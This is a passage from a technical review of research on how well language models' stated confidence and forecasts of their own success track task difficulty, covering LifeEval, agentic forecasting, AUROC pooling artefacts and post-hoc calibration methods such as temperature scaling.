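Question sets that differ in difficulty also differ in subject, format and number of options, any of which could affect confidence. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the age at death and states its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. An estimate for an 80-year-old man is nearly certain to be within 20 years of the truth, while an estimate for a 25-year-old will probably be off by more than one year.

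The researchers did not need to know when any particular person died. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give $q_i(s)$, the probability that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. To die at age $i$, a person who is now $a$ years old must survive every year before $i$ and then die. For a guess of $k$ years with a radius of $r$, the chance of being right is therefore

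$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr),$$

counting only ages from $a$ upwards. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that everyone who reaches 100 has a 30% chance of dying in each year after that. For a person aged 100, a guess of 101 with a radius of one year covers ages 100, 101 and 102. Its score is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.147, or about 0.66.

Difficulty is 1 minus the score of the best possible guess, so in this example it is 0.34. Unlike population difficulty, it doesn't depend on which other models were tested. The best possible guesses would score 56.8% on average, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. Nearly all of them chose sensible ages, so almost all the differences between them are in their confidence.

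With a radius of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is

$$\text{confidence} = 28.8 + 0.56 \times \text{accuracy},$$

with both in percent. Confidence moves by about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy, and the two are equal at about 66%. Two points can't show whether the relation is really straight, but they show that confidence covered only 46 points of a range in which accuracy covered 82.

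Confidence tracked difficulty much more closely in reasoning models than in chat models. For each model, the researchers regressed overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a coefficient near 1 means that it hardly falls at all. The average was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Since all the models scored close to the best possible, confidence fell by roughly 0.83 points for each point that accuracy fell in reasoning models, and by roughly 0.27 in chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest coefficient, 0.053. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, had 0.192, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.327.

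Some of the reasoning models may have done well by remembering the life tables. A language model used to check the written reasoning behind each answer found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. Recalling the tables is a legitimate way to know the odds, but it makes LifeEval a weaker test of how these models judge difficulty when they have no such values to recall. The result for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more informative, because only one of its 751 responses showed clear use of the tables and its coefficient was still only 0.18. Dropping every response with any sign of the tables left the two group averages almost unchanged, at 0.197 and 0.728. The coefficient for o3 rose from 0.189 to 0.412, but only 36 questions remained for that estimate.

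### Why confidence lags behind

Some of the hard-easy effect in people may come from how researchers measure it. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a plot of overconfidence against accuracy has accuracy on both axes. Bad luck that lowers a group's score therefore makes the test look harder and the group look more overconfident. Juslin, Winman and Olsson criticised the human studies on similar grounds in 2000. The criticism applies to the comparison between question sets above, but it applies much less to LifeEval, because the life tables fix the difficulty in advance and the score is an exact probability that luck doesn't affect.

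Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as an explanation, in line with work by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) on random error in human judgement. On this view, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds only partly when accuracy changes. For noise to have this effect, it has to pull confidence towards the middle. If a model stated the right probability plus an error that was as often positive as negative, the errors would cancel, and average confidence on the hardest LifeEval questions would be 9.6%.

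It can do so in two ways. Near the ends of the scale, errors have room in only one direction, since a model that should say 5% can say 40% but can't say −30%. A model may also be unsure how hard a question is and hedge towards its average accuracy $\mu$. On questions where its true chance of success is $p$, its average confidence is then

$$\bar{c}(p) = \lambda p + (1 - \lambda)\mu,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0, if the model can't detect difficulty at all, to 1, if it detects it perfectly. A model that hedges like this can be perfectly calibrated. Take a model that is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones, meets equal numbers of both and can't tell them apart. It should say 70% every time. An observer who sorts the questions by difficulty will find it 20 points underconfident on the easy ones and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones, but the model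 couldn't have done better with what it knew. A hard-easy effect is therefore evidence of a fault only if the model could have detected the difficulty.

In LifeEval it could, because the question states the radius. Hedging also doesn't explain why confidence equals accuracy at 66% on the line. If a model hedges towards its average accuracy, the two should be equal at that average, which was 53%. So confidence is too high in general, and it also responds too weakly to difficulty. On the line, overconfidence on the hardest questions is 24.6 points, with about 5 from the general shift and 19 from the weak response.

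Training could account for the shift. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback will teach models to state high confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, by Leng and colleagues, reports that the reward models used in this training favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. But rewarding confidence should raise it on easy tasks too, and ten of the 11 models were underconfident on the SAT passages. This training can explain why confidence is too high on average, but not why it changes too little with difficulty.

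Stated confidence may fall more slowly than accuracy even after training that takes confidence into account. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning was still underconfident on MATH-500, a fairly easy set of mathematics problems, and overconfident on the harder MinervaMath and AIME 2026. Adding a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning reduced both errors.

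### How much depends on the way of asking

Stated confidence may depend on the prompt. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. When they asked for the confidence and the answer in separate prompts, overconfidence fell and sensitivity to difficulty came closer to the human level. Telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layman also changed its confidence but not its accuracy.

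The separation may help partly because a model that has just given an answer tends to rate that answer highly. Kim and Kang tested this on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by inserting an answer into the model's response and letting the model write only the probability. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 4 points more than another model's wrong answer. Over all questions, correct answers received only 6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. Confidence that differs so little between right and wrong answers can't fall much when a harder test produces more wrong answers.

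In the same experiment, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised stated confidence on a set of trivia questions by 11 points on average, about twice the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A gap of 10 points between two datasets could therefore come from the way their answers are worded, which is a good reason to distrust small differences in the table of question sets. This is less of a concern for LifeEval, which uses the same wording at every level of difficulty and still found overconfidence of 25 points at one end and underconfidence of 11 points at the other.

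Larger models' stated confidence also seems to depend less on the format requested. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and again in phrases such as "to a large extent". Agreement between the two formats, on a measure where 1 means identical ratings, was 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for a Qwen3 reasoning model and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B.

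### Newer models

The models that Michael and colleagues tested are now at least a generation old. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested 12 somewhat newer models on 38 tasks at two levels of difficulty. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, an older collection of varied tests. The hard ones come from benchmarks on which current models still fail often, such as the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered and then rated its confidence from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled and treated as a probability.

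The table gives results for five of the models, in percentage points. The typical gap is the square root of the calibration part of the Brier score, so it measures the size of the error but not its direction.

| Model | Overconfidence, standard tasks | Typical gap, standard tasks | Typical gap, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | 8 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10.2 | 10 | 34 |
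| GPT-5.2 mini | +10.8 | 11 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 | 16 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25.2 | 25 | 50 |

The gap at least doubled for every model in the table. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe confidence as almost always too high, and low accuracy leaves little room for underconfidence. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered only 27% of the hard questions correctly, so a typical gap of 50 points must be mostly overconfidence. Part of the increase may come from the marking, because the researchers accepted answers to Humanity's Last Exam only if they matched the reference exactly, which rejects some correct answers. Forecasts a model makes before attempting a problem can be even further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model put its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures at 62% on average and solved 10% of them.

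Low accuracy doesn't always bring overconfidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models three times each on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four categories. One category, which should have been the hardest, consists of questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The better models were underconfident on these questions. They stated about 25% confidence, the level of a random guess among four options, but were right more often than that.

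These questions are obviously difficult, and the prompt stated that 25 means a random guess. Many hard questions don't look hard. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions about local history, customs and language in 11 language groups, each with a short factual answer. In the paper's analysis of difficulty, average scores were 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. A question about a regional mourning custom is worded much like one about a famous battle, so the wording doesn't indicate that the model was trained on little text about the subject.

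The calibration figures in *MSQA* need some caution because the calibration test may have used different answers from the main evaluation. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68% of the questions correctly, so stating 100% confidence every time would have given it an ECE of 0.32, but its reported ECE is 0.39. Chen and colleagues also don't report confidence separately for each level of difficulty, so their results show overconfidence on a hard benchmark, but not how confidence changes as its questions get harder.

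*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, found a similar limit in how well models judge difficulty. The models rated the very hardest problems as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely followed their success rate. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy.

Newer models seem to be better calibrated overall, though not in every case. On the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the Brier score fell from 0.251 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.183 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.145 for Sonnet 4.6. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the last improvement, since Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by the one human volunteer who took the test. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score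 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test.

Sánchez tested more recent models on a harder kind of work, searching through documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six models answered 41 questions about a fictional investment firm's files, three times each. In the clean condition they had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the buried condition they had the whole collection. Weighting the published confidence groups by their size gives these averages, for answers with a numerical confidence:

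| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried | Confidence, clean | Confidence, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 81% | 91% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87% | 74% | 92% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 73% | 100% | 94% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 83% | 74% | 96% | 95% |

Confidence fell less than accuracy in all six models. On average, confidence fell by about 4 points and accuracy by about 9. There were so few questions that most of the changes in individual models are uncertain. After Sánchez removed two faulty questions, only Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a fall in accuracy clearly larger than chance would explain. In both, confidence fell by about half as much as accuracy, which is similar to the result in LifeEval.

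A second measure of difficulty is the number of linked steps a question requires. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6-sol answered every two-step question correctly but only 67% of the five-step ones. Its stated confidence in that condition was always between 90% and 100%, so it could have fallen by at most 10 points while accuracy fell by 33. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 57% while its confidence stayed at about 99% or above. These figures rest on only seven five-step questions. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably smaller.

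The same model can be overconfident on one task and well calibrated on another. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), but the gap was 16 points on Sánchez's clean documents. Most models tested on the portraits in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated.

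Newer models are not necessarily more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Declining to answer differs from stating low confidence, but both depend on detecting that a question is too hard.

### Asking about effort instead

Other self-ratings may predict failure better than confidence does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had models rate their effort, their ability to do the task, their understanding of it, and three more emotional qualities such as pleasantness, then measured how well each rating predicted failure. For most models, effort or ability did better than confidence. The best single rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, but the gain would probably be somewhat smaller in use, because the best of the seven ratings was chosen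 after seeing the results.

Effort also seemed better calibrated on hard tasks. When the researchers treated low effort as a high chance of success, the typical gap from accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B was 11 points, compared with 50 for confidence. For GPT-5.2 mini it was 30 points, compared with 39. This comparison is harder to interpret than the AUROCs, because an effort rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. The reversed scale may happen to give low numbers where accuracy is low. On the standard tasks, it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's chance of success by 17 points, while the model's stated confidence was within 3 points of its accuracy.

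Still, the ratings carry some information about the particular model. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, as they should if the rating reflects how hard the task is for the model itself. Reported effort still predicted failure after the researchers accounted for response length and outside ratings of task difficulty. Its advantage was greatest on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. On tasks that depend on recalling a fact, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, probably because a model can recall a wrong fact with as little effort as a right one.

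## Can a model tell before it starts which tasks it will fail?

Most of the experiments so far asked for confidence in an answer that the model had already written. A forecast comes earlier, when the model has only the task description. For a task $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$\text{forecast} = P(Y = 1 \mid x), \qquad \text{confidence in the answer} = P(Y = 1 \mid x, y).$$

A good forecast is the average of the confidence a model should have after each possible attempt. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a task look sound and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40% look shaky and are right 15% of the time. The forecast should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which is the model's success rate on that task.

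Forecasts matter most when attempts are expensive, as they are for agents, models that work through a task over many steps by running commands and using other tools. A model's confidence in its finished work helps people decide whether to use it, but by then they have already paid for the attempt. A low forecast of success lets them skip the task or give it to a stronger model or a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate their accuracy in such decisions and others underestimate it, depending on the subject as well as the model.

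### Forecasts from the task description alone

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers turned off written reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden working before estimating its chance of success.

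All the models were overconfident, although the prompt warned that wrongly predicting success would lead to a very serious mistake. Most still did better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above the ones they couldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this, except among Claude models, whose overconfidence also fell steadily as capability rose. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several GPT and Llama models.

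Models' forecasts of their own success do fall when a whole benchmark gets harder. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two 9-billion-parameter models on two sets of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. For each task, they averaged five of a model's forecasts and compared the average with its success rate over repeated attempts, usually 32.

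| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Success, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

From the easier set to the harder one, predicted success fell by less than true success in all three models, so there is a small hard-easy effect here too. For Tmax-9B, true success fell by about 24 points and predicted success by about 22. Across the three models, the drop in predicted success was roughly 80% to 90% of the drop in true success, compared with the 56% that Michael and colleagues found on LifeEval. Most of the overconfidence on the harder set was already present on the easier one.

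Average forecasts can follow difficulty well even when forecasts for individual tasks are far off. On one task involving authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21. It would have had a better score of 0.20 if it had forecast its average success rate of 73% for every task, so even the best of the three models lost more through miscalibration than it gained by telling tasks apart.

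Forecasts that are much too high can still help with choosing tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for 87 open conjectures were overconfident but had an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. This evidence is weak, though, because there were only nine successes, and several came from closely related problems solved by the same method.

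### What models do with their forecasts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. Each contract was a Python task that paid \$1 for a correct solution and cost \$1 for an incorrect one, and a model could decline it. Half of the tasks were solvable. If a model accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable tasks and a share $a_F$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

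$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_S - a_F).$$

Accepting everything and declining everything both give zero, and perfect foresight gives \$0.50.

The models' decisions were close to rational given their forecasts. Each model mostly accepted contracts above some threshold of stated confidence and declined those below it, with the threshold set at a risk-averse level. But the models' forecasts were too high, so they still made poor decisions.

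Models saw the outcome of every contract they accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it accepted about half, which is the right proportion. Its profits rose although its AUROC did not, because its forecasts already contained some information about which tasks were solvable, and it used that information better by declining more contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Even the models that learned to decline more contracts still predicted success on more than half of them.

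The contracts were an easy test in one respect, because a model could choose correctly based on general difficulty, without information about its particular strengths. The solvable tasks came from 271 that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable ones came from 193 that every model had failed.

Confidence can also change a model's decision without changing its ability. In *Nudgeability* (2026), the researchers inserted a confident or a doubtful phrase into a model's reasoning and let it continue. Doubtful phrases made the models more likely to use a tool instead of answering unaided, by a median of about 21 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and task. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem alone.

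### Does it help to see the work?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether forecasts of success improve as the work proceeds. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One copy of a model did each task and a second copy estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the code but not run it. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and in some runs it was told to look for bugs first.

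| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

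Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success after seeing patches that worked 22% of the time. Before the work began, it had predicted 99%.

In all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewer had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task, the early forecast was a 45% chance of success because the model might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer put the chance at 82% because the code looked sensible, but the patch failed.

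The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the differences is statistically significant. For Gemini 3 Pro, both values are close to chance.

Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The fall was slightly larger in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they asked agents for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 easier software tasks. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after their first step. Their agents judged their own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues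 had another copy of the model read the record, which may explain some of the difference.

Confidence stated late in a task is much more reliable in web research than in coding. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step while searching for answers to difficult questions. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no signal the researchers tested exceeded 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, so early confidence often referred to a line they later dropped. The result probably differs from coding because a research agent may end up with a page that matches every clue in the question, whereas the patch reviewers could not run the tests that would have shown whether the patches worked.

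In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, models overestimated their scores on hidden tests by 13 to 40 points on average, even after reading the complete logs of their own finished runs.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and raised the cost per patch from \$0.23 to \$0.52. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the model became more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Rescaling the ordinary review scores gave much better calibration without the extra work. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two models found real faults, but with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

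### How pooling easy and hard tasks inflates AUROC

An AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 sounds as if a model can tell which of its attempts will fail. It may only show that the model can tell easy tasks from hard ones. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two real software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a forecaster gives every run of the easy task a 90% chance of success and every run of the hard task a 10% chance. AUROC compares each of the ten successful runs with each of the ten failed ones, which makes 100 pairs:

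| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same forecast. The arithmetic is the same for ten easy and ten hard tasks attempted once each. A model that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones scores 0.90, even though it can't rank two tasks of equal difficulty.

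In general, if $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In large benchmarks $\lambda$ is tiny. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of pairs compared different tasks or different agents, so the pooled figure provides almost no information about individual runs. Pooled figures for token probabilities have the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a measure with a pooled AUROC of 0.80 but only 0.58 for answers to the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a probe that seemed to predict whether a mathematics solution would be correct from its first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.85 when pooled but 0.50 within single problems.

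How much this matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing which tasks to give an agent wants to know which ones are easy, and a pooled AUROC is a fair measure of that. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs on 500 coding tasks with a tight budget, trying the tasks in turn solved 53 of them, while ranking them by another model's success rate, adjusted for the cost of each task, solved 167. The second figure is optimistic because the ranking used costs that nobody would know exactly in advance.

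Stopping a bad run early requires information about that particular run. In the same replays, early stopping helped only when a monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but existing monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 in the first few steps.

Pooling tasks also limits what the forecasting experiments show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues compared a model's forecasts across different tasks, so the model could achieve an AUROC above chance just by estimating how hard each task is in general.

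### Training an agent on how its attempts end

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to teach agents to forecast and to separate the different reasons why a forecast might rank well. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action and states a confidence $c_t$. The target is the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, $h_t$:

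$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t).$$

The training ignores whether individual steps are correct, because a step that looks wrong may still lead to success by another route. The agent makes six attempts at a task, and every step in an attempt gets that attempt's outcome as its label. The reward for a stated confidence $c_t$ is $1 - (c_t - Y)^2$, or 1 minus its Brier score, where $Y$ is the attempt's outcome.

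Long episodes also make AUROC harder to interpret. Failed attempts usually run until the step limit, while successful ones stop early, so most late steps come from failures. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, a rule that used only the step number and gave later steps lower scores had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's stated confidence. Hathidara therefore reports four versions of AUROC.

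| Version | What it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Task difficulty, step number, foresight |
| Between-task | The average confidence of different tasks | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step number, foresight |
| Depth-matched | The same step number in attempts at the same task | Foresight |

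Foresight here means recognising that one attempt at a task is going better than another attempt at the same task. Looking only at the first three steps removes most of the effect of step number, because a rule based on step number alone scores 0.50 on those steps.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, on ALFWorld with four variants of the reward. The pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while the share of tasks the agent solved stayed at about 20%. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

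Expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rare success was. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The gain in ranking came mainly from recognising hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Within tasks, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, and no variant improved significantly. Training also didn't help the agent choose which tasks to continue after a few steps. If it continued only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, it succeeded on 36% before training and 35% to 36% after.

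Results were more hopeful on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. On tasks with both successes and failures before and after training, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But Hathidara could not show that the confidence reward caused this gain, because training the agent only to state its confidence in the right format gave a similar within-task AUROC over those steps.

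## Can confidence be corrected so that it holds for easy and hard tasks alike?

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and states a confidence of 0.80 every time. It gets 95 of the easy questions right and 65 of the hard ones. All 200 answers fall in one confidence bin, and 160 of them (80%) are right, so ECE is zero. Yet the model's confidence is 15 points too low on the easy questions and 15 points too high on the hard ones.

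In the earlier bet, where a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, acting on all 200 answers breaks even. Acting only on the easy ones would gain 75, but the model's confidence doesn't distinguish them from the hard ones. Real test sets can hide the same problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that when researchers pool several kinds of question, the easy kinds can dominate the result and mask poor calibration on the hard ones.

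### One correction for every answer

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct confidence after training. It converts a confidence $c$ to log-odds, divides by a positive number $T$, and converts back:

$$c_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. When the model scores several options, the method divides every score by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities. Developers choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on answers they have already marked:

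$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \ln c_{T,i} + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_{T,i})\right].$$

In the example, raising the confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 requires a temperature of 0.47, and lowering it to 0.65 requires 2.24. A single temperature gives all 200 answers the same new confidence. The best shared confidence is the overall accuracy, 0.80, so the fit returns $T = 1$ and leaves the confidence unchanged.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It looks for the function $m$ that best predicts the outcomes and never decreases as confidence rises:

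$$\min_m \sum_i \bigl(y_i - m(c_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(c_i) \le m(c_j) \text{ whenever } c_i \le c_j.$$

Isotonic regression replaces each confidence value with the accuracy at that value, and merges neighbouring values wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 are right 50%, 40% and 80% of the time. The first two values both become 0.45, and the third becomes 0.80. Isotonic regression can also move confidence across 0.5, which temperature scaling can't. No temperature could turn a 77% forecast into 22%, the actual success rate of Gemini 3 Pro's software patches in the previous section. But like temperature scaling, isotonic regression uses only the confidence value, so it also leaves the 200 answers at 0.80.

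When questions have two options, neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can move a less confident answer above a more confident one, though isotonic regression can create ties. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) says that scaling methods in general preserve this ranking, but temperature scaling can change it when questions have more than two options. The chosen option within each question still stays the same. For example, if one question has option probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and another has 0.50 and three of 0.167, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top probabilities to 0.60 and 0.75, which reverses their order.

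Hu (2026) tested temperature scaling in *Safety-Flag*, where six open-weight models decided whether to flag about 1,400 posts, prompts and other texts as unsafe. Hu used the token probability of each decision as its confidence. All six models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fitting one temperature per model on half the items cut expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

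Hu also simulated sending the least confident half of the decisions to a human reviewer. The error rate among the remaining decisions was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17.3% overall. For OLMo-2-7B it was 24.7%, compared with about 32% overall, even though OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking. Scaling doesn't change these error rates because it keeps the decisions in the same order of confidence, so the same half would go to the reviewer. With a fixed threshold such as 0.80, scaling would change only how many decisions are accepted without review.

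### How far the best temperature varies

The best temperature for the same models can be below 1 on one set of questions and above 1 on another. If every answer had the average confidence for its question set, the results of Michael and colleagues would imply a temperature of about 0.7 for the easy science questions and about 4.6 for the logic puzzles. This calculation is rough, but a compromise between the two values would clearly be wrong for both sets.

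Even similar question sets can need different temperatures. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), a Llama model's best temperature for one measure of confidence was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, both of which test factual knowledge. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset. Sometimes no finite temperature fits best. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which studies confidence in agents' work, capped the temperature at 15 for cases where the fit kept improving as the temperature rose. An infinite temperature would give every answer a confidence of 0.5, whatever its original confidence.

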